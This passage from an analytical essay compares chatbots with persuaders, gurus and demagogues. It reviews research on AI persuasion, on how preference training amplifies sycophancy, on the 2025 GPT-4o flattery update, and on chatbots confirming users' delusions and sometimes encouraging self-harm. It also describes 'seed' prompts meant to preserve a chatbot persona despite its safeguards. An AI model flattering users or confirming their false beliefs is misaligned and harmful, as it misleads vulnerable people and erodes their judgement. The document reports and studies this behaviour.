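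AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points). This result fits more than one explanation, because people who know little may rely more on cues, but they also have more to learn from facts.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by keeping the length and speed of an AI's messages the same and varying only the number and quality of its claims. If weak claims persuaded as well as strong ones, that would suggest that people treat the number of claims as a cue. Asking participants for their opinion after every message, instead of only at the end, would show whether their opinions changed gradually or all at once.

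### Charisma or advocacy

The AI's advantage was having more to say, which isn't charisma by Weber's definition. Weber excluded influence that comes from skill in discussion, and participants who didn't know whether they were talking to a machine can hardly have obeyed it for its extraordinary gifts.

A closer comparison is a barrister who has read every document in the case and can produce the relevant page at once. But a barrister faces an opponent who has read the same documents and a judge who can punish a lie. In a chat, the user has to act as both opponent and judge, usually with less knowledge than the chatbot and no time to prepare.

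The participants in the 2026 experiments did these jobs badly. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly correlated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so whether the advocate was well informed depended on which model a participant got.

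The Gish gallop is a fair comparison here because in both cases the listener heard more claims than anyone could check. The difference is that most of the AI's claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and Scott would not have said that of Gish's. If the claims are true, the listener may come away better informed as well as persuaded.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations without that instruction. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and put them to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user and continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. Another model then identified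 which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply contained.

It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of them, followed by framing (presenting the facts in a particular light), in 34%. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63% contained a technique and 23% appealed to logic. People relied more on negative emotion and personal experience than the chatbots did. In conversations about mental health, the chatbots gave encouragement in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall.

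The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an appeal to logic can be as simple as giving a reason, and a useful answer to almost any question gives reasons. The labels are also rough. Two people who labelled the same sample of chatbot replies agreed only moderately on the less common techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques, but no real users took part, so the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

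Still, the chatbots' ordinary style was close to the most persuasive one in the political experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax policy is likely to get several reasons and facts, and if these mostly favour one side, they may persuade that person even if no one intended it.

When the researchers told the models to persuade, the models appealed to logic and framed the facts more often. The share of replies inviting the user to think the matter over fell from about 21% to under 4%.

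## Flattery and agreement

The persuaders in the political experiments tried to change people's opinions. Psychics, gurus and demagogues often win followers with less effort, by telling them that what they already believe or hope is true.

### Telling listeners what they hope to hear

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates calls rhetoric a kind of flattery and likens it to pastry-making. He says that if a doctor and a pastry cook had to compete before children, the doctor would starve.

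A psychic flatters one client's character and prospects. About three quarters of Hyman's recipe for a reading was praise, and Freud's patient forgave a failed prophecy that she would have the children she wanted. A guru's praise tends to come with a demand. Telling pupils "You are ready for this" implies that they have risen above ordinary people and makes refusing the next step feel like letting the teacher down. A demagogue praises a whole crowd as the decent, sensible people whom the powerful despise, and may say what many of them think but feel they can't say.

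Praise like this can be true. A good piano teacher also tells a pupil they are ready for a harder piece, but will sometimes say they aren't.

### Why an obvious liar can seem authentic

Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, tried to explain why many of Donald Trump's supporters in 2016 found him authentic even though he told obvious lies.

"The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue" distinguishes two kinds of lie. Bill Clinton's denial of an affair with Monica Lewinsky was a "special-access" lie, because he knew the facts and his listeners didn't. Someone who tells this kind of lie hopes to get away with it and still pretends to respect the truth. A "common-knowledge" lie is one that anybody can check, such as Trump's claims about the size of the crowd at his inauguration. It openly breaks the rule against lying, which the establishment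 insists on. Listeners who think the establishment has shut them out may take the lie as a protest, and as a sign that the speaker is on their side, because he has given up any chance of the establishment's approval.

To test this, Hahl and his colleagues ran two online experiments, with 424 and 400 people. Participants ranked paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and were then told they had one of two personality types, which the researchers had actually assigned at random. They then read about a student election fought over a campus alcohol ban, with one candidate of each type.

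In both experiments, some participants read an account that gave a grievance to the group whose candidate opposed the ban, and the others read an account that did not. In the first experiment, this group were outsiders, and in the grievance account the student government seemed to serve itself. For example, the rival candidate, who belonged to the group in power, had ignored a student's request for help with financial aid. In the other account, he had gone out of his way to help the student. In the second experiment, the group were the old guard. In the grievance account, the college had begun to side with newcomers against its traditions, and in the other, the dean wanted to protect those traditions.

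The candidate who opposed the ban then dismissed research linking alcohol to sexual assault, saying that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. This was true for half the participants, but the other half had just read that a journal had published the research. In their version, the candidate also accused the researchers of a "radical feminist agenda". All participants rated his authenticity from 1 to 7, but the averages below include only participants of his own type.

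| The candidate's group | Honest version | Lying version |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a grievance | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Outsiders without one | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Old guard with a grievance | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Old guard without one | 4.72 | 3.68 |

Loyalty to the group wasn't enough to make a lying candidate seem more authentic. Without a grievance, the candidate's own side found him less authentic when he lied, and the other side never found him more authentic when he lied. In the first experiment, the pattern was much the same for men and women, and for Trump and Clinton voters. In that experiment, even aggrieved participants rated the liar slightly less considerate than the honest candidate (3.07 against 3.36).

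The effect was nearly two points in the first experiment, partly because the honest candidate seemed less authentic once his group had a grievance. In the second experiment, it was only half a point. The lie and the insult always appeared together, so the insult alone may have caused the effect. The election was also imaginary, and participants had nothing at stake.

Eight days after the 2016 US presidential election, Hahl and his colleagues surveyed 402 people about Trump's claim that the Chinese had invented global warming. Most Trump voters accepted that the claim was false, and they were more inclined than Clinton voters to see it as a protest against the elite. But the researchers had told respondents that it was false, so the survey doesn't show that Trump voters would have recognized this on their own.

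A demagogue may endorse his listeners' grievance even when they know his facts are wrong, but the people he insults will hold it against him. A chatbot can endorse a grievance in private without angering anyone else, and can endorse the opposite grievance for the next user.

### How preference training rewards agreement

Developers don't set out to make a chatbot flatter people. Sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, can come from preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it mathematically from the raters to the finished chatbot. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for preference training.)

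Suppose a user writes that their credit score is bound to go up this month because they have just paid off their car. The mistake is understandable, but a score can dip for a while after someone pays off a loan. The chatbot drafts two replies, and each of 100 raters picks the one they think is better.

| Reply | Raters who prefer it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations! You've earned this, and your score will show it." | 60 | 0.41 |
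| "Congratulations! Your score may dip at first, though, because you've closed an account." | 40 | 0 |

The scores come from the model that predicts raters' choices, known as a reward model. In the most common version, the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 60% preference gives a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Only the gap matters, so the table sets the lower score at zero.

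Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores, without letting it drift too far from the model they started with. In the idealised case that Shapira and his colleagues analyse,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the developers push. If the chatbot agreed with this user 30% of the time before training, it agrees 39% of the time when β is 1, 59% when β is 3 and 76% when β is 5. A modest majority among the raters has produced a chatbot that is wrong three times out of four.

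Developers can also have the chatbot write several drafts and send the one with the highest score, as Hackenburg and colleagues did to make their models more persuasive. With four drafts, the user would get an agreeing reply whenever at least one draft agreed, which would happen 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. A 51 to 49 split among the raters would have given the same result, because this method uses only the order of the scores.

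Training has much less to amplify in a chatbot that hardly ever made the mistake beforehand. If the chatbot had agreed 1% of the time, a β of 3 would raise that only to about 3%.

Training can push a model towards flattery or away from it. Shapira and his colleagues took questions in which a user hinted at a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several drafts made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Although corrections scored higher on most questions, a chatbot that went along with about a third of its users' mistakes would still be a poor adviser.

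Shapira and his colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters tended to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers had allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may prefer a wrong reply because they want to spare the user's feelings, or because they share the user's mistake. For example, many people would expect paying off a car loan to raise a credit score. If shared mistakes matter much, the worst rater is the person who asked the question, and the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply collects that person's rating. Shapira and his colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes chatbots more sycophantic, but they haven't tested this.

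One remedy is to subtract points from any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 30%. These replies are hard to detect automatically, however, because people often imply a belief without stating it. Training against an imperfect detector may favour flattery that it misses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that user ratings can push a chatbot towards flattery after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

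The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that in some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, although none identified sycophancy as the problem. Automatic tests and trials with a small number of users gave good results, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

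By Sunday it was clear that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat personality faults as a reason to hold a model back, even if users seem to like it.

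This is one company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it contains no figures. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up ratings are only a likely cause. Still, the episode fits the theory well, because users trying out the new version were in the position of Plato's jury.

### A flatterer without a motive

Human flatterers usually want something, such as a fee, a vote or an inheritance. Listeners know this and give the praise less weight. Few customers, for example, believe a shop assistant on commission who says the expensive coat suits them best.

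A chatbot may flatter people without anyone intending it to. This can happen because raters chose slightly more agreeable replies, and training then made the chatbot more likely to write them. Perhaps the closest human case is Hyman as a young palm reader. He wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but his clients' satisfaction shaped both what he said and what he believed.

The company behind a chatbot earns more if people come back, so it has a reason to tolerate flattery that users enjoy. But flattery that users notice is bad for business, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update within days. People usually discount a compliment when they suspect a motive, but someone chatting about a quarrel with their sister is unlikely to be thinking about the company's revenue.

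### Being told that you were right

A quarrel is a good test of sycophancy because the chatbot gets only one side's account. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects the user. Their 2026 paper in *Science*, under the same title, adds an experiment.

Researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do, seems to be a difference of 49 percentage points, averaged over three collections of messages.

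One of those collections came from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted the case of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

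Cheng and her colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models excused the writer in 51% of them. The human rate on these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected them for that verdict. Reddit's verdicts aren't always right, though crowdworkers' judgements gave similar results.

The newest of these models is more than a year old, and developers have had since spring 2025 to work on the problem, so the rates may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026. Flattery's effect on readers is less likely to have changed.

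To measure that, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute from Reddit, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

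| Effect of the agreeing version, compared with the disagreeing one | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

"Repair" meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

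The remaining experiment, with 801 people, labeled the same replies as coming from either an AI or a human. People trusted the supposed human more, but the replies swayed them equally under either label. Telling people they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from being swayed.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret, because there was no neutral chatbot. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people tended to read them as approval. In the live experiment one version backed the user and the other condemned them, so the 25% gap might come mostly from the backing or mostly from the condemnation. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants may well have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that told them to apologise would have misled them. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and didn't check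 who apologised.

Participants often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and did so about equally for the agreeing version and the other one. In the experiment that varied the label, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This fits the idea that people discount flattery only when they can see a motive for it. They allow for loyalty when a friend takes their side, but the same judgment from a machine can seem impartial.

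### Whether flattery changes minds

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about whether flattery helps a chatbot persuade.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The chatbot took one side or the other, or had no instructions about its view. A control group recorded their own thoughts without a chatbot. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

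When told to argue that feminism hasn't gone far enough, the chatbot moved people 0.96 points towards that view. When told to argue that it has gone too far, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. Without instructions, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A chatbot that only flattered people would have left everyone roughly where they started, or a little more extreme.

Another model then read the transcripts and classed a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot hadn't really challenged the user. It classed 98% of the conversations without instructions as sycophantic, and about 87% of the others. Sycophancy had no detectable link with changes of opinion, but people in the sycophantic conversations enjoyed them more, thought the chatbot agreed with them more, and found it more persuasive.

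In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had advisers argue for particular answers to reasoning questions. They found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success.

Neither study assigned flattery at random, which weakens both results. In the voice study, only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy. Its estimated effect on opinion was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.4. That range includes an effect as large as the one the chatbot achieved by arguing that feminism has gone too far. In the study with reasoning questions, persuasion may have led to flattery instead of the other way round. An adviser whose listener has just accepted the answer will naturally write "Exactly, well reasoned", and a count of strategies would then link flattery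 with success that came before it.

The tasks differ too. A reasoning question has a right answer, and praising people's thinking might protect their pride when they learn that their answer may be wrong, which would make it easier for them to change it. Most people have already heard many arguments about feminism, and a compliment gives them no reason to think differently about it.

"Sycophancy" also means different things in these studies. In the voice study it was largely a matter of manner. A chatbot could argue against a user's opinion for ten minutes and still count as sycophantic if it softened every objection. Cheng and her colleagues varied the verdict, by having the chatbot say that the user had behaved well or badly. In one experiment they also varied manner separately, by making the reply either warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like, and this made no difference to how strongly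 people felt they were in the right. The two studies are therefore more compatible than they first seem, because a pleasant manner changes people's opinion of the chatbot and the verdict can change their opinion of themselves.

The voice study found no sign that agreement also hardens existing opinions, which would have meant people at either end of the scale moving further out after a sycophantic conversation. But this comparison again rested on only about 40 conversations. The results on quarrels look more like hardening, since most people presumably begin with some sympathy for their own side. But the researchers asked people how far they felt in the right only after the chat, so it's unclear whether agreement strengthened that feeling or disagreement weakened it.

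There is better evidence that flattery makes people more likely to return to a chatbot. In these experiments, people were randomly assigned to receive flattery or not, and they said they were 13% more likely to use the agreeing chatbot again, whether the dispute was imaginary or their own. But an intention stated at the end of a paid survey is weak evidence of a habit, and Cheng and her colleagues didn't record whether anyone returned.

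## How a listener becomes a follower

Followers give a leader their time, money or obedience, and let the leader settle questions they used to decide for themselves. Returning to someone who praises you doesn't by itself make you a follower. Gurus have turned some listeners into followers, usually in stages.

### The way into a guru's circle

Sociologists and former members tend to describe similar stages, though few people pass neatly through all of them. At first, someone has a need, perhaps for company in a new city or for an explanation of a death. Members of the group give them a lot of attention. The newcomer agrees to something small, such as supper, then to a weekend course, then to a month. The teacher tells them they have a special part to play. The newcomer sees less of friends who doubt the group. When one of the teacher's promises fails, the other members help the newcomer explain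 it.

Most of this is ordinary. A rowing club also welcomes beginners warmly and asks for one morning a week, which eventually becomes five. But rowers don't expect their coach to choose whom they marry, as many followers of the Korean religious leader Sun Myung Moon expected him to.

Followers' need is easy to exaggerate. Sustained Action's *The Followers and Their Quest*, an excerpt from Len Oakes's book *Prophetic Charisma*, describes recruits as mostly educated and middle-class. They usually join between 18 and 28, while single, when people are expected to decide on work, marriage and religion anyway. Oakes notes that many scholars think love, hope or a search for meaning attracts them more than need does.

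### How few of Moon's guests stayed

Moon's Unification Church, whose members newspapers called Moonies, had a reputation in the 1970s for brainwashing young people. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, experienced its methods herself in a small way. Barker (2011) recalled being "flattered and fascinated" by an invitation to speak at a conference with several Nobel laureates, before she discovered that the church had sent it.

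She went on to study the church for years and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Her survey of 1978–79 covered 224 British members, 217 people attending workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one, according to BRIN, a catalogue of statistics on religion in Britain.

According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), members never left a guest alone and complimented them constantly. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. In San Francisco, members gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The reviewer compared these methods to a salesman's and concluded that they worked "a bit, but not very well". Of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

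Of every 1,000 volunteers, about 900 left within a week or so, another 60 left over the next two years, and 40 stayed. These people had been interested enough to give up a weekend, so the share who stayed among everyone members approached in the street must have been even smaller. Nine out of ten guests would be unlikely to leave so soon if the technique overpowered their will.

The figures don't prove that the remaining 40 chose freely. The same compliments may have affected someone who was lonely that month much more than someone who wasn't. *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker's review of research on such groups, discusses the brainwashing theory alongside explanations based on what pushes people out of the wider society and what attracts them to a movement. Her figures fit these explanations better, because nearly everyone at a workshop got the same treatment and very few stayed.

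### Teaching one another to see a gift

Most British recruits had never met Moon when they joined, so his magnetism can't have won them over. In *Charismatization* (1993), Barker argued that members learned to see him as charismatic. She used the title word for the process by which a group produces a leader's charisma. Older members tell newcomers stories about the leader and show them by example how to react to him. When newcomers first hear him speak, they already expect someone extraordinary, so an ordinary remark may strike them as wise.

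*Charisma and Authority in New Religious Movements* applies the same idea to groups from the Children of God to Sahaja Yoga, and describes the leader's image as a collective myth that followers help create and maintain. Weber had said that charisma exists only while followers recognise it. Barker adds that people have to learn to recognise it, usually from one another and not from the leader.

### The flood that didn't come

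A broken promise should test such recognition. Psychologists' most famous account of one is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she wrote that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect the believers beforehand. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe.

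No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the little group had spread so much light. Her followers had turned away most reporters until then, but now they contacted the press themselves.

Festinger attributed this to what he called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with the facts. People who have given up their jobs and reputations for a belief find it painful to admit they were wrong. If fellow believers support them, they will keep the belief and look for converts, since each convert makes it seem more plausible. He and his colleagues thought the same process might help explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

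### What the researchers' own notes show

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's private papers, some of which the archive had only recently opened. Kelly concluded that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this.

The case supports the theory only if the group hardly recruited before the prophecy failed and recruited eagerly afterwards. But from April 1954 onwards, Martin's messages told her to spread the news. The Laugheads sent her writings to flying-saucer clubs, and that autumn a magazine printed two of Charles Laughead's letters about her prophecy, although the book says nobody published the first. The psychologists also judged similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they treated this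 as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half with a visiting airman, and they cited this as energetic recruiting.

Kelly's evidence from 18 December is weaker than the rest. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so recruiting on that day could equally be a response to disappointment, as Festinger's theory predicts. The letters and messages from the spring, summer and autumn don't have this problem.

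The observers also influenced the group they were studying. One of them, Liz Williams, invented a dream about a man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Members decided almost at once that Riecken was spiritually important. They called him Brother Henry, waited for him before starting a meeting and begged him for messages. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement with any message at all.

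On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him outside and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, replied, "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." Riecken went back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. The book's best example of belief surviving a failure therefore came after encouragement from Riecken, one of its authors.

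The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. She later gained new followers under the name Sister Thedra. The 24 books of her teachings that they compiled contain no defense of the 1954 prophecy.

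### What is left of the theory

Kelly counts Martin's remark to the magazine as a recantation. It is at least as plausible to read it as a reinterpretation, which is how Festinger said believers respond, because nothing could show that a spiritual lifting hadn't happened. Kelly also found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted, and all three went on seeking messages from space. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly paid too little attention to this wider belief in contact from space, which Gulyas thinks grew deeper after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that by Festinger's own standard, only continued belief in the particular prophecy would count.

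Studies of other groups give the theory little support. Kelly lists studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prediction did not increase recruiting and often reduced it. Some scholars have nevertheless concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures. Kelly's *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025) attributes this conclusion to survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are easier to study than groups that vanished. According to the article, the most common outcome is that the group ends. Groups that derive their predictions from an accepted source, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on a leader's own revelations.

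Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance mainly in laboratories, so the idea doesn't depend on Martin's group. Committed people can explain away a failure, at least for a while and especially with help from others. But the claim that failure usually strengthens a group's belief has lost its best-known evidence. Weber's older view, that a prophet who keeps failing loses authority, fits these cases better.

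### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Sociologists rarely get to observe people treating a chatbot as a guru. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were studying their own employer's product.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They called this disempowerment potential. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: authority projection,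 emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

Severe cases were rare. Conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to judgements and actions were rarer still. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The subject made a large difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. (A tiny rate still means many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.)

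Authority projection was rarer than vulnerability. Mild cases included remarks like "you're the expert on this", which may be sensible. In severe cases, users addressed Claude as "Master", "owner" or "guru", asked its permission for routine decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. The researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave the chatbot. Mentor or expert adviser was the most common role. Owner and master were fairly common, while god, parent and husband were less common.

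According to the summaries, some of these users were doing creative role play or pretending to be a pet. In some conversations the roles were reversed, and the user made Claude call them "Master". A title is therefore weak evidence that someone has handed over their judgement. Still, signs of real harm were more common when authority projection was more severe.

In the conversations that distorted users' beliefs most severely, Claude usually confirmed what the user had already suggested and seldom invented claims outright. Some users suspected that colleagues or intelligence services were following them, and Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" about coincidences and technical faults. Others believed they were prophets or gods. Most of these conversations grew more extreme because the user built on each confirmation and asked for another.

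### Why people liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied users' reactions and changes over time in a second collection of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had already happened. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they didn't think it was false. Those who had acted against their own values rated it well below average. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." Ratings therefore help detect a bad outcome only when the user notices it.

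The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was spread over several months, and other explanations are possible. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the sample. An increase in conversations on risky subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

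All these figures depend on a model's ratings of single conversations. The researchers report that more than 95% of these ratings fell within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels. Random ratings would pass it 62.5% of the time if the human ratings were evenly spread across the levels.

The larger limitation is that transcripts show risks to a user but seldom show what happened to them. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who quits a job on Claude's advice may never mention it again. But a user who calls Claude "Master" may also be less dependent on it than the transcript suggests, since they might ask a sister for advice the next day and take hers instead.

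### Nineteen people in a spiral

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

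A language model searched the messages for 28 features, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as having feelings or consciousness. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Nine had theories of impossible science, such as faster-than-light travel.

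Some users developed rituals, and one tried to found a church. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, and it replied with a description of a being who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the description into one new conversation after another and kept improving it. Eventually the chatbot wrote that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

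When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. For violence towards others, the paper gives two different rates of encouragement, 17% and 33%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to declare their love.

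### A mathematical discovery near Toronto

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported it in The New York Times in August 2025 after going through the full transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update to GPT-4o, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation turned to his own ideas about numbers, which the chatbot praised as groundbreaking. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities.

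Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He finally asked Google's Gemini, which answered that there was almost no chance it was real, and he stopped believing it. He later helped Moore and colleagues find participants.

Asking again and again seems prudent, but a little arithmetic shows how it can go wrong. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 1% chance their idea is a breakthrough, and that they expect the chatbot to say yes three times as often to a real breakthrough as to a mistake. If they treat each answer as fresh evidence, then

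odds after *n* yeses = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

Five yeses raise the listener's confidence from 1% to 71%, and eight raise it above 98%. Each step follows from the one before, but the listener is wrong to count one chatbot's repeated answers as if they came from different experts, because a chatbot that agreed once is likely to agree again. Gemini's answer was more useful because it came from outside the three-week conversation.

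### Seeds, spirals and "Spiralism"

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, described a pattern in public posts by chatbot users. It had become common that spring, mostly among GPT-4o users. The chatbot takes on a named personality that talks about awakening, recursion and spirals, and the two begin to treat each other as partners in a mission. The user posts the chatbot's manifestos online and shares "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar personality in someone else's chatbot. Lopez called this loose set of beliefs Spiralism.

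She compared these personalities to parasites because they spread through their users' efforts and often harm those users. The comparison holds even if the chatbot wants nothing. A language model continues the text it is given, so a page written in the voice of an awakened being tends to produce more of the same, and people pass on the pages that impressed them. Shanahan and colleagues noticed similar stock imagery in their work on the *Xeno Sutra*.

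Lopez thought that heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. This was her impression from reading posts, which leave out anyone who had the same experience and told nobody.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

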